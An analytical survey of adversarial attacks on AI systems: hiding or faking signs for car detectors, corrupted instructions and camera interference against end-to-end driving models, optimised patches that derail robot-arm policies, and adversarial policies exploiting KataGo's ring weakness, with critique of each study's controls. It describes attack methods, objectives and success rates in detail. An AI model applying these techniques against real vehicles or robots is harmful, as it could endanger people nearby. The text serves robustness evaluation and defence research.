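With such a memory, an attack that hides a sign has to succeed at every moment when the system could detect and store it. An attack that fakes a sign has to succeed only once. If *fⱼ* is the attack's chance of success at moment *j*, there are *m* such moments, and the outcomes are independent, then

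$$P_{\text{hide}}=\prod_{j=1}^{m}f_j\qquad\qquad P_{\text{fake}}=1-\prod_{j=1}^{m}(1-f_j)$$

Suppose the detector looks for a sign at ten moments, and an attack has a 90% chance of fooling it at each. Hiding a sign requires fooling the detector all ten times, which has a probability of 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. Faking a sign requires fooling it only once, so the attack fails with a probability of one in ten billion. Even an attack with a 10% chance at each moment would fake a sign 65% of the time. To hide a sign 90% of the time, an attack would need a chance of about 99% at each moment.

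Wang and colleagues applied these formulas to success rates they had measured at different distances, with full access to the detectors. With memorisation, the estimated success of RP2 at hiding a stop sign fell from 56.8% to 6.6%, that of FTE from 47.5% to 5.2%, and that of SIB from 87.1% to 45.1%. Another attack from the team that designed SIB fakes a stop sign. In single pictures it was only about a third as successful as SIB, but with memorisation its estimated success was 87.6%, almost twice SIB's. Memorisation therefore makes a car less likely to miss a real sign under attack but more likely to accept a fake one, which could make it brake for no reason.

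These estimates assume that an attack's success at one moment is independent of its success at another. If an attack instead works either during the whole approach or not at all, perhaps because of the light, a 90% chance at one moment remains a 90% chance overall. The car park results suggest this pattern, since every combination worked in either all three attempts or none. If the attempts were independent, an attack with a 35% chance of success would work three times in a row in only about 4% of cases.

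The number of moments also depends on speed. If a car can detect a sign from 30 metres and needs one second to store it, there are about 13 moments at the test speed of 5 mph but only two at 35 mph. If the attack has a 90% chance of hiding the sign at each moment, it would succeed 25% of the time in the car park and 81% of the time on the road. The slow test may therefore have made hiding attacks look weaker than they would be in traffic.

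Memorisation can't explain all the failed attacks. The car without memorisation resisted all six combinations the researchers tried, and the car that two attacks fooled had it. Poor transfer between the public detectors and the private ones probably explains many of the other failures.

### Scoring a car that drives itself

Many newer systems replace the chain of programs with an end-to-end model, a single network that turns camera images into a planned path or into steering and braking. Some of these models also process language. A vision-language-action model, for example, takes images and a written instruction, describes its reasoning in words and outputs a path. (Most earlier attacks on such models targeted robot arms.)

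Researchers test these models in two ways. In an open-loop test, the model plans a path for recorded images, but the plan has no effect on the next image. In a closed-loop test, a simulator carries out the plan, so a small steering error changes what the camera sees next. Errors can then add up, or the model can correct them.

Open-loop tests are easier to run, but their results are harder to interpret. In *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Zeng, He and colleagues (2026) made barely visible changes to the images given to two driving models, TransFuser and SimLingo. They counted an attack as successful if the planned path led to a collision, left the road or strayed too far from the lane. In most settings, between 86% and 88% of attacks succeeded. Computing each altered image took 6.7 seconds, far too long to alter every picture from a moving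 car. They propose altering only a few pictures at critical moments, but an open-loop test can't show whether the car would recover afterwards.

Closed-loop tests often use a driving score, which is the percentage of the route that the car completes multiplied by a penalty factor for each offence. The version in *AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026), which uses the simulator CARLA, has factors of 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting a vehicle, 0.65 for hitting a fixed object, 0.7 for running a red light and 0.8 for running a stop sign. A car that finishes the route but runs one red light and hits one vehicle scores 100 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 42. The score also counts standing still as a failure, although this is usually less dangerous than leaving the road. Zeng and colleagues therefore also count separately how often the car leaves the road, hits something, strays from its route or gets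 stuck.

Sahu and colleagues attacked the cameras of Transfuser and another end-to-end model, Interfuser, on a 1,130-metre route. They simulated blur from sound waves that disturb the camera's stabiliser, coloured stripes from electromagnetic interference, and digital changes that add ghost objects. Without an attack, Transfuser scored 100 and Interfuser 74. With blur in every picture, the scores fell to 0.13 and 1.47.

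The smaller differences between their scores are much less reliable. Three of Interfuser's attacked runs scored 100, better than its run without an attack. Transfuser scored 100 when the strongest interference affected every fourth picture, but 21.6 when it affected only every eleventh. Disturbing fewer pictures is unlikely to make the driving worse. The scores look like single runs, since many match the exact penalty for one or two offences, and chance events in traffic can change such a result completely. Sahu and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on whether the stripes happen to cover something important.

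### Subtracting what would have gone wrong anyway

A closed-loop test needs a control condition because simulated cars also make mistakes when nobody attacks them. Geng, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Driving in Corner Case*, build one into their test by running each traffic scene twice. In one run, the other vehicles repeat movements recorded in real traffic, and the tested model drives among them. The test then chooses a new path for one of the other vehicles from 32 predicted ones, using the score

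$$\text{Score}(\tau)=p\cdot c^{\,w_c}\cdot e^{-w_jJ}$$

Here *p* is how likely a real driver is to take the path τ, *c* is larger when the path would hit the tested car sooner, *J* measures how jerky the movement is, and *w_c* and *w_j* are weights. The scene then runs again with the other vehicle on its new path. The scores and completion rates of two end-to-end models, UniAD and VAD, dropped sharply. The comparison shows that the other vehicle's behaviour caused the drop, but it doesn't show that a good driver would have avoided the collision. Running the same scene with a human or a simpler driving program could show that.

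Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues (2026), in *ReasonBreak*, subtract ordinary errors step by step. They tested two versions of Alpamayo, NVIDIA's vision-language-action model for driving, by corrupting only the written instruction with random capitals, scrambled words and wrong characters. At each time step *t*, they calculated the excess deviation

$$\Delta_t=D(o'_t,\,o^{\text{ref}}_t)-D(o^{0}_t,\,o^{\text{ref}}_t)$$

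where *o*′ is the car's position in the corrupted run, *o*⁰ its position in a clean run, *o*ʳᵉᶠ the reference position and *D* the distance between two positions. If the car is 2.5 metres off in the corrupted run and was 1 metre off at the same moment in the clean one, the excess is 1.5 metres. The attack counts as successful if the average excess stays above a threshold over some unbroken stretch of the drive.

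By this measure, the corruption changed the path in 72% of 50 scenes for Alpamayo 1 and 48% for Alpamayo 1.5, which had further reinforcement learning. The effect on safety was much smaller. Alpamayo 1 had about three or four more collisions than in the clean runs. Alpamayo 1.5 often left the road even without corruption, and some corrupted runs left it less often. Driving a metre or two from the usual position can be harmless on an empty road, so a high rate of changed paths doesn't mean a high rate of accidents.

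Subtracting the average drift does not remove the differences between runs. If two clean runs of the same scene can end up 1.5 metres apart, an excess of 1.5 metres may be due to chance, and a chance excess is more likely to be counted when the rule accepts any stretch of the drive. Applying the same rule to pairs of clean runs would show how often this happens.

The closed-loop runs also involved no search. The researchers used one random corruption at each step, so the 72% is closer to a measure of ordinary sensitivity to garbled text than to a worst case. In open-loop tests, they searched through up to 100 corruptions per scene. This changed Alpamayo 1's reasoning in 84% of scenes but its path in only 34%. Changes in the reasoning were only weakly related to changes in the path, so the model's written explanation is a poor guide to whether an attack has affected its driving.

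### Does removing the tracker remove the protection?

An end-to-end model has no separate tracker to make up for a few bad pictures. In a chain like Autoware's, an error in every eleventh picture would not delete a record, because that takes five misses in a row, or create a false one, because that takes three detections. Sahu and colleagues disturbed every eleventh picture in six of their runs with Transfuser, and it scored between 21.6 and 60 in all six, compared with 100 in the clean run. This suggests that brief errors can affect an end-to-end model's driving more directly, although a single clean run is not much to compare against.

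Attacks on language-based models can also last for more than a few frames. In *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2025) put printed patterns on a simulated bus shelter and billboard to try to make three models, Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD, recommend driving on towards a pedestrian or steering towards a barrier. While the car had to decide, a pattern made for the model being tested moved its output towards the unsafe action in 78.5% to 89.1% of frames. A pattern made for one of the other models did so in 64.7% to 79.4%.

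Whether a filter over time would help against such an attack depends on how it combines the pictures. Suppose the attack succeeds in 70% of pictures, independently, and the car uses 11 of them. If the car follows the majority, the attack succeeds 92% of the time, so the filter is worse than none. If the car brakes whenever at least one picture leads to a recommendation to brake, the attack succeeds only 2% of the time, but a single false alarm is enough to stop the car.

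None of these studies tests the same driving model with and without a tracker, so they can't show how much protection a tracker provides. Interfuser comes closest to combining both designs, because a separate safety controller limits the actions that its network can choose. It generally lost less of its score under attack than Transfuser did. Sahu and colleagues attribute this to the controller, though the two models also differ in other ways. The controller also made Interfuser drive slowly and stop unnecessarily, and in the run without an attack it ran out of time after 74% of the route.

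## How much of a robot's failure under attack is due to the attack?

Like the simulated cars, a robot arm controlled by a neural network often fails when nobody attacks it. A harmless picture in front of its camera can make it fail even more often, so a tester has to subtract both effects to measure the effect of the attack itself.

### From camera images to movements

The robot arms in these experiments are controlled by vision-language-action models, the same type of model as Alpamayo in the driving tests. *Eva-VLA* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) describes how they work. For each camera image, the model also takes an instruction, such as "open the middle drawer of the cabinet", and outputs seven numbers: three for the change in the hand's position, three for its rotation, and one for the gripper. A program that chooses a robot's movements like this is called a policy. The tests are closed-loop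 and run until the task is done or time runs out.

Most of the studies attack OpenVLA, an open model, and test it on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark. LIBERO has four suites of ten tasks each, called Spatial, Object, Goal and Long. The tasks in Long have the most steps.

### One patch for many frames

A patch that misleads the robot in a single picture is of little use, because the picture changes with every movement. Han, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, therefore took frames from many runs, with different tasks and arm positions, and inserted the same patch into all of them. Their attack, DURA, searches for the patch that brings the robot's movements closest to a chosen one, such as standing still. It minimises

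$$\mathcal{L}(p)=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\sum_{i} w_i\,\mathcal{L}_i\big(y_{b,i}(p),\,a_i^{\star}\big)$$

Here *p* is the patch, *B* the number of frames, *y* the model's output for number *i* in frame *b*, and *a*\* the chosen movement. The weights *w* are 1.0 for position, 0.5 for rotation and 0.2 for the gripper. Averaging over frames serves the same purpose as averaging over room echoes in the attacks on speech recognisers.

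To keep the patch looking natural, DURA starts from an ordinary picture, adds noise, and has a diffusion model remove the noise step by step. After each step, it adjusts the picture in the direction that lowers the loss. The white-box version gets this direction from the gradient, and the black-box version estimates it from 2,048 random variations of the patch at each of 100 steps.

### Subtracting the two controls

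The table shows how often OpenVLA failed on LIBERO. The harmless patch is an ordinary, unoptimised picture, and TMA-NES is an older attack that Han and colleagues adapted for black-box use.

| Condition | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 15.3% | 11.6% | 20.8% | 46.3% | 23.5% |
| Harmless patch | 27% | 38% | 26% | 67% | 39.5% |
| TMA-NES, black-box | 43% | 36% | 30% | 60% | 42.3% |
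| DURA, black-box | 100% | 96% | 68% | 80% | 86.0% |
| DURA, white-box | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Han and colleagues count every failure under attack as a success for the attack, which gives their black-box attack a success rate of 86%. The robot would fail 23.5% of the time without the attack, and putting any picture in view adds 16 percentage points. The optimised pattern accounts for the remaining 46.5 points, a little over half of the total.

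On a hard suite an attack has less room to add failures, so it also helps to calculate the share of otherwise successful runs that it spoils:

$$\frac{F_{\text{attack}}-F_{\text{harmless}}}{1-F_{\text{harmless}}}$$

where *F* is a failure rate. For the black-box attack this gives 46.5/60.5, or 77%, if we assume that the attack never rescues a run that would have failed. The raw rates suggest that the attack worked better on Long (80%) than on Goal (68%). With the control subtracted, it added 13 points on Long and 42 on Goal, and it spoiled 39% and 57% of the otherwise successful runs.

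The average failure rate under TMA-NES is 42.3%, only 2.8 points higher than with a harmless patch, and on Object and Long it is lower than with the harmless patch. Without that control, TMA-NES would look like a moderately successful attack. If each average comes from about 400 runs, as the whole-number percentages suggest, a gap of 2.8 points could easily be chance.

The controls are uncertain. The no-patch rates match those in *Eva-VLA* to the decimal, which suggests that both papers took them from an earlier publication. If so, part of the 16 points might reflect differences in set-up. The choice of harmless patch matters too. In *Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a random patch made OpenVLA fail 49.5% of the time on average, ten points more than Han and colleagues' picture did. With that control, DURA's black-box pattern would account for 36.5 points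 instead of 46.5. Testing several harmless patches would show how much the failure rate depends on the patch chosen.

Han and colleagues also computed patches on a version of OpenVLA trained on recordings of a real robot. They tested these patches on other versions of the model in the LIBERO simulator, although they label the results "physical". The black-box patch caused failure in 79.3% of runs and the white-box patch in all of them.

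A robot can fail without doing what the attacker wanted, so Han and colleagues counted how often its movements matched the one the attacker chose. The share was 25% without a patch, 67% under the black-box attack and 82% under the white-box attack. They conclude that inserting a patch is not enough to cause this increase, but they compared the attack only with runs without a patch, and a harmless picture might also make the arm hesitate.

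The same subtraction helps to judge a defence. Zhang and colleagues retrained the part of OpenVLA that processes images to keep its attention on the relevant objects, then optimised a new patch against the retrained model. The model failed in 28.6% of runs with this patch, 24.6% with a random patch and 23.5% with no patch, so the attack added only about four points over a random patch. However, they optimised the new patch for the same objective as before, which was mainly to draw the model's attention to the patch. The retraining was meant to prevent that, so an attack with another objective might do better.

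### Printed patches and real arms

Han and colleagues also printed a patch and showed it to a Franka arm that was putting a slice of bread into a basket. The arm stopped when the patch appeared, resumed when they removed it, and stopped again when they put it back. This is good evidence that the sheet of paper caused the stops, since nothing else changed. But they did not show the arm a harmless printed picture, so the test can't separate the effect of the pattern from that of the paper. They also tested only one task with one fixed camera, and did not report the number of trials.

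Two other studies report success rates on real robot arms. Zhang and colleagues ran 100 trials per condition on each of three tasks with a PiPER arm. Their printed patch lowered average success from 72% to 23%. In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran 50 trials per condition with a ROKAE arm. The attack lowered success from 72% to 12% on one task and from 58% to 8% on another.

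Neither study gives a success rate for an unoptimised printed patch. In Zhang and colleagues' simulations, a random patch raised OpenVLA's failure rate by 26 percentage points. If a printed random patch had the same effect on the PiPER arm, the optimised pattern would account for 23 of the 49 points lost. The real share could be larger or smaller, and a few dozen more trials with an unoptimised patch would have given an estimate.

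### Policies the attacker has never seen

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *One Patch, Many Policies*, optimised a patch against FastWAM, a policy that also learns to predict how the scene will change. In the simulator, they placed it under an object the robot had to move, then tested it on four other policies. They also tested a random patch in the same place. Each failure rate in the table comes from 400 runs, and the optimised patch is the stronger of two versions.

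| Policy | No patch | Random patch | Optimised patch | Added by the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM | 4.5% | 37.75% | 67.5% | 29.75 points |
| LaWAM | 1% | 7.75% | 63.25% | 55.5 points |
| Cosmos Policy | 1.5% | 14% | 61.25% | 47.25 points |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 3.75% | 12.5% | 50% | 37.5 points |
| π0 | 7% | 23.75% | 74% | 50.25 points |

The pattern added the fewest points over a random patch on FastWAM, the policy it was made for, because a random patch already caused so many failures there. It also caused a larger share of otherwise successful runs to fail on three of the four unseen policies (55% to 66%) than on FastWAM (48%). Attacks therefore transfer much better between these policies than between speech recognisers with separate origins.

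The patch's effect depends heavily on its position. When the researchers moved it to fixed spots on the table, OpenVLA-OFT failed in only 13% to 22% of runs. When they put it under the second object in two-object tasks, 293 of 300 runs failed. In 265 of those, the robot had already handled the first object correctly. This suggests that an attacker can choose which part of a task to disrupt, though the researchers did not test a random patch under the second object.

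### After the patch is gone

A car's tracker can compensate for a few bad images, but a robot arm that has moved the wrong way is in a different place when the images return to normal. In *Beyond Patch Removal*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested whether the robot can still finish its task. They inserted a patch into both camera images of OpenVLA-OFT, a faster successor to OpenVLA, and removed it about two seconds after it began to alter the robot's movements. The robot then had its remaining time to finish the task with clean images.

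On the Long suite, 36.2% of these runs succeeded with the adversarial patch, compared with 95.7% with a random patch and 100% with no patch. Wu and colleagues added two stricter controls, which disturbed the robot's movements directly with random errors as large as those the adversarial patch had caused. With these errors, 89.9% of runs succeeded. When the errors also kept pointing in the same direction, 87.0% succeeded.

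The patch therefore did about 51 points more harm than errors of equal size and steady direction. Wu and colleagues do not know why the patch's errors are harder to correct. All the failures were time-outs, and no object left the workspace, so some of these robots might have finished with more time. The patch was purely digital and stayed at the same place in the image even when the wrist camera moved.

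### Attacks built from the start of a task

Most attacks use frames from complete runs, which an outsider may not be able to record. Wang and colleagues computed a patch from only the first frames of a task and used it for the rest. OpenVLA failed in 59% of runs when they used 10 frames and in 81% when they used 30. The attack still needs some access to the model's internals, because it places the patch where the model's attention is highest.

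These rates are hard to interpret because the simulations include no harmless patch. On Long, three older attacks with 10 frames caused failure in 12% to 37% of runs, which is lower than the 46.3% failure rate for OpenVLA without any patch in Han and colleagues' table. Wang and colleagues may have left out runs that fail anyway. If so, subtracting Han and colleagues' control rates from theirs would be wrong, because it would remove some ordinary failures twice.

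### Ordinary changes of light, viewpoint and layout

Robots also fail when someone moves the camera or changes the lighting. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten policies under such changes without searching for harmful ones. OpenVLA's failure rate rose from 23.5% to 98.9% with a changed camera view, 95.6% with changed lighting and 68.4% with a changed layout. The camera and lighting rates are higher than the rate under DURA's black-box attack, so an attack isn't needed to show that OpenVLA is fragile.

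By contrast, OpenVLA-OFT failed in about 98% of runs under Zhang and colleagues' patch, compared with 40.3% with a changed camera view, 14.2% with changed lighting and 22.9% with a changed layout. In this model, the attack exposes a weakness that ordinary changes mostly leave hidden. Fei and colleagues attribute much of the resistance to lighting changes to a second camera on the robot's wrist, whose close-up view changes little.

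Some newer policies handle changed lighting well but still often fail when the camera view changes. The policy in *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) failed in 1.7% of runs with changed lighting and 30.3% with a changed view. In *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), changed lighting lowered the success rate by only 1.6 points, but the policy failed in 90.2% of runs with a changed view. *ΔWAM* (October 2026) reports failure in 1.8% of unchanged runs, 39.1% with a changed view and 41.6% with a changed layout.

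*Eva-VLA* compares random changes with the worst ones a search can find. The search tries ten settings at a time, measures how badly the robot does, and draws the next ten closer to the most harmful. It can turn objects, move a light, or change where an ordinary picture, such as a barcode, sits on the tabletop. The table gives average failure rates. Without any changes, OpenVLA failed 23.5% of the time and the newer π0.5 failed 4% of the time.

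| Change | OpenVLA, random | OpenVLA, searched | π0.5, random | π0.5, searched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turned objects | 56% | 83% | 35% | 86% |
| Lighting | 38% | 63% | 5% | 12% |
| Ordinary picture on the table | 33% | 71% | 12% | 46% |

An ordinary picture in a badly chosen place made OpenVLA fail in 71% of runs, not far below the rates for DURA's black-box patches, so part of a patch's effect may come from its position rather than its pattern. The figures for turned objects need more caution because the search could choose any orientation, including one that left a cup on its side, and the paper reports no check that another program or a person could still do the task.

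How fragile a robot seems also depends on how much variation a benchmark treats as ordinary. Random lighting made OpenVLA fail in 38% of runs in *Eva-VLA* but in 95.6% in *LIBERO-Plus*, which also changes the light's colour and switches shadows on or off. *LIBERO-Plus* also moves the camera up to twice as far away, which is unlikely to happen by accident if the camera is bolted to a stand. To predict failures in a particular workplace from these rates, a tester would first have to measure how much the lighting and camera position vary there.

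### What the simulated tasks leave out

Policies can do well on LIBERO without fully understanding the task. When Fei and colleagues deleted the instruction, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on the Object suite. When they changed the instruction to name a different object in the same scene, success fell almost to zero, and the robot tended to go for the original object. Part of what it learned seems to be where to move in familiar scenes. An attack on LIBERO may therefore measure how easily a patch disrupts a practised movement, and the patch could have a different effect on a robot that has to find objects in a new kitchen.

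Like the driving score, the benchmark counts standing still as a failure, and it doesn't distinguish that from hitting a person or dropping a pan. DURA is usually meant to make the arm stand still, which may be the safest thing a robot under attack can do. To learn whether an attack makes a robot dangerous, testers would have to count collisions, dropped objects and excessive force separately, and compare those counts with the same two controls.

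## Does superhuman skill protect a Go program from attack?

The robot policies often failed even when nobody attacked them, so limited skill might explain much of their weakness. Go programs provide a test of this explanation because the best ones play better than any person. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points. A player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

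### An opponent in place of a perturbation

One study altered a board position by adding two moves, much as an attacker might alter an image. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, object that an attacker who can force the program's moves has easier ways to win, such as making it resign. Their own attacker can only place stones or pass, like any other player. The attack is therefore a strategy for the whole game, called an adversarial policy, trained to make one particular opponent fail.

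The idea for attacking Go programs comes from experiments that Gleave and colleagues published in 2020, in which simulated humanoid robots competed against each other. Those robots performed below human level, and an opponent could often win just by causing small changes in their movements. The experiments left open whether a highly skilled program would also be vulnerable.

Attacks with legal moves can also be much simpler. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) tests models that predict the next move in a board game. One of its attacks picks the legal move most likely to make the model reply with an illegal one, and an attacker that picks legal moves at random serves as a control. An attack on a strong Go program has to plan further ahead, because the trap takes many moves to set up.

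### Training an opponent for KataGo

Wang and colleagues attacked KataGo, then the strongest Go program available to the public. Its neural network estimates how promising each possible move is and how likely each player is to win. KataGo then searches by trying out promising moves and replies and revising its estimates. Researchers measure the search in visits, roughly the number of positions that KataGo examines before each move. The network learned by playing against itself. Idealised versions of self-play provably lead to play that no opponent can exploit, so one might expect this training to protect KataGo.

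The attackers had gray-box access, meaning they could run KataGo's network on any position but could not read its weights or compute gradients. They started with a random network, the adversary, and trained it in games against frozen copies of KataGo, using only the adversary's moves as training data. The adversary first played early versions of KataGo, then the latest version, and finally the latest version with more and more search.

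The trained opponent searches too. When it is KataGo's turn, the search draws a reply from KataGo's own network. On its own turns, the search next explores the move *c* with the highest value of

$$\bar V(c)+\alpha\,\pi(c)\,\frac{\sqrt{S(x)-1}}{1+S(c)}$$

Here *V̄*(*c*) is the average estimate for the positions examined after the move, and π(*c*) is the opponent's initial rating of the move. *S*(*x*) is the total number of positions examined so far, *S*(*c*) is the number examined after that move, and α sets how much to explore. Suppose α is 1 and *S*(*x*) is 101. A move with an average estimate of 0.50, an initial rating of 0.2 and 49 positions examined scores 0.50 + 0.2 × 10/50 = 0.54. A move with an average of 0.45, a rating of 0.1 and only four positions examined scores 0.45 + 0.1 × 10/5 = 0.65, so the search explores it next.

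The first opponent trained in this way exploited the rules by getting KataGo, playing without search, to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. The opponent won 99.9% of games after training with only 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. It lost all 1,000 games against a version of KataGo with a simple rule against early passing. Wang and colleagues then trained a new opponent against this version.

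### A ring of stones

The new opponent exploits a mistake KataGo makes about groups that form a ring. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the researchers' website, describes the trap. The opponent builds a small group, and KataGo surrounds it. The opponent then surrounds KataGo's ring from the outside and captures it. KataGo could usually save itself by capturing the small group first. But its estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game and often collapses only one move before the capture.

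David Wu, KataGo's creator, offers an explanation in Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*. Whether a group can survive often depends on the empty points it encloses, and players judge each point by a rule of thumb about the stones at its corners. The rule works for ordinary groups but can fail for a group that loops back on itself. People can also misjudge such groups at first, but they learn the exception from a few examples. These groups are very rare in KataGo's training games, so the network seems to treat them like ordinary ones.

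The new opponent won every game when KataGo played without search. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo used 4,096 visits, enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best human players. The opponent won 82% of games at one million visits and 72% at ten million. With only 50 games at each of these levels, the difference between the two rates could be chance, but both are clearly lower than 97.3%. More search therefore helps KataGo, but ten million visits take more than an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware.

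The trained opponent loses to amateurs. A program that beat KataGo by playing better Go would also beat amateurs, so the opponent's wins must come from a specific weakness in KataGo.

A person can also exploit this weakness. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert among the researchers, learned the attack from game records and then won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without a computer's help. He won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically anyone. Others have since used the attack against several other strong programs, including Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo.

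The trained opponent won only 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Its search predicted KataGo's replies, but these programs played different ones. Both programs share KataGo's weakness, but this transfer attack alone would have made them look fairly safe.

### Training on known attacks

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the ring attack was already under way, and they later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that by May 2023, KataGo won 94.1% of 2,000 games against the original opponent, even without search. But when Wang and colleagues trained their opponent further against the defended network, the opponent won 47% of games at 4,096 visits, still by capturing a ring.

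Tseng, McLean and colleagues repeated this test on later networks in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). The defence had reduced the original opponent's win rate to 0%, but a retrained opponent won 92% of games. Retraining it took only 8% as much computation as the defence. The original opponent had become a static attack set, while the retrained one was an adaptive attack. This difference matters just as much for language-model defences.

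Tseng and colleagues don't say how much KataGo searched when they report the 92% win rate, and opponents win less often as KataGo searches more. The table shows their more detailed results, except that the two figures for the undefended network come from Wang and colleagues. The last column compares the total computation used to train the opponent with that used to train the network it attacked.

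| Network | Trained opponent | Network's visits | Opponent's win rate | Opponent's relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo 2022, undefended | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| KataGo 2022, undefended | Original ring attack | 10 million | 72% | 10% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
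| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift attack | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Another retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Another retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds of defence | Last opponent in the series | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| After nine rounds of defence | Last opponent in the series | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| After nine rounds of defence | New ring attack | 512 | 81% | 5% |
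| Transformer | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

In the gift attack, which involves no ring, the opponent leads KataGo to give up two stones in a line of play that depends on capturing one back, but a rule against repeating earlier positions forbids the recapture. This attack is much less effective when KataGo searches more.

In February 2024, KataGo's developers added positions from the gift attack and the retrained ring attack to its training games. By May, the ring attack's win rate against KataGo at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%, and the gift attack lost all 200 test games. Tseng and colleagues then retrained a ring attack against the May network and won 75% of games at the same number of visits. Each update stopped the attacks it was built for, but attackers could still find others.

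### Nine rounds of attack and defence

If one update is not enough, a developer can alternate between attack and defence. Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo against the latest opponent, trained a new opponent against the improved network, and repeated this nine times. During the defence phases, KataGo played 18% of its games against the opponent and the rest against itself.

With at least modest search, each new network beat nearly all the earlier opponents. Even at 65,536 visits, the last network still lost 42% of its games to the last opponent. The researchers also trained two opponents without access to the intermediate networks, as an outside attacker might. These won 81% and 91% of games at 512 visits but only 4% and 5% at 4,096, so the nine rounds had made new attacks harder to find.

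In some rounds, the defence looked more successful than it was. The new opponents in rounds five, six and eight did poorly against networks that used 16 or more visits, but the opponent from round nine later beat those networks too. The earlier searches for strong opponents had probably got stuck.

Whether the attacks took little computation depends on the comparison. The last opponent's 26% is relative to a total that includes KataGo's original training. In the ninth round alone, training the opponent took 1,005 days on one graphics processor, while training the defence it beat took 85. Over all nine rounds, the attacks used 18 times as much computation as the defences. Defending against a known attack therefore takes relatively little computation, but a developer who wants to stay ahead of attackers also needs the computation to find the attacks.

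The defence made KataGo slightly weaker in ordinary play. The original network won 66% of its games against the final defended network when both used 4,096 visits. The defended network was still far stronger than any person.

### A different kind of network

KataGo's network at the time was convolutional, so it mostly combined information from neighbouring points, which might explain why it misjudged large rings. To test this, Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. They estimate that the program reaches the level of top human players at 32,768 visits, and it won two of three games against professionals.

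The transformer made the same mistake. The original opponent won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits without retraining, and a retrained one won 78% at 65,536 visits. The researchers also built a position on a small board in which Black was winning, but the transformer estimated White's chance of winning at 79.9%. When they changed one stone to break the ring, the estimate correctly fell to 1.7%. This comparison is much stronger evidence that the ring caused the error than a lost game would be.

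The experiment rules out convolution as the sole cause, but attacking the transformer took substantial computation. The opponent's total training used more than four times as much computation as the transformer's, mostly because it included the earlier training against KataGo. Retraining the opponent against the transformer took 409 processor-days, compared with 563 to train the transformer itself.

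KataGo has since adopted transformers. The project published the first official release to support them on 29 July 2026 and added the first ones to its public training run on 25 August. It describes them as stronger and more efficient than all its earlier networks. The earlier experiment suggests that the new design alone won't remove the weakness, although the transformer it tested had far less training.

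Wu told Go Magic that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong, thanks to examples people added by hand. He still considers the underlying problem unsolved, because rings can combine with other features of the board in too many ways to cover them all. To find out how well the new networks resist ring attacks, testers would have to train opponents specifically against them.

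### Three measures of robustness

Limiting the size of the perturbation makes no sense for a Go opponent, who may make any legal move. Tseng and colleagues therefore propose three other measures.

A Go program is human-robust if it makes no game-losing blunder that a person would avoid. The standard uses a hypothetical observer who knows everything about the game and may hand some of the program's decisions to a person of ordinary skill. The program is not human-robust if that person, without hindsight, would consistently and deliberately do much better. None of the tested networks meets this standard, because an amateur would capture the group inside the ring.

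Training-compute robustness is the cost of training an opponent that wins often enough. For a program π, it is

$$R_p(\pi)=\min\big\{\,C(\pi_{\text{adv}}):\ \Pr(\pi_{\text{adv}}\text{ beats }\pi)\ge 1-p\,\big\}$$

where *C* is the computation used to train the opponent π_adv, which may not use more computation per move than π. A successful attack gives only an upper limit on this cost, because a cheaper attack may exist. For a win rate of 50%, the limit can never exceed the cost of training π itself, since a copy of π would win half the games.

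In the tests at 512 visits, the trained opponents used 600. When Tseng and colleagues reduced this to 64, three of the opponents still won between 55% and 91% of games, so those three could win without using more visits than the Go program.

Inference-compute robustness is how quickly a program's results improve as it searches more. As a baseline, each program played a copy of itself that had a fixed amount of search. A program is not robust in this sense if it needs more extra search to beat an attacker than to beat its copy. All the defended networks failed this test against their strongest attackers but did fairly well against some others, such as the gift attack. A program can therefore overcome one attack by searching more but still make a blunder no amateur would make when it faces another.

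### How rare are these positions?

The attacks on KataGo show that a program can be very reliable on average and very unreliable in the worst case. Training may even have made one weakness worse, since as the transformer grew stronger, it lost more often to the original opponent. This is not evidence that skill makes programs more vulnerable in general, because that opponent was trained against a strong network, and weaker networks may have other weaknesses that it doesn't exploit.

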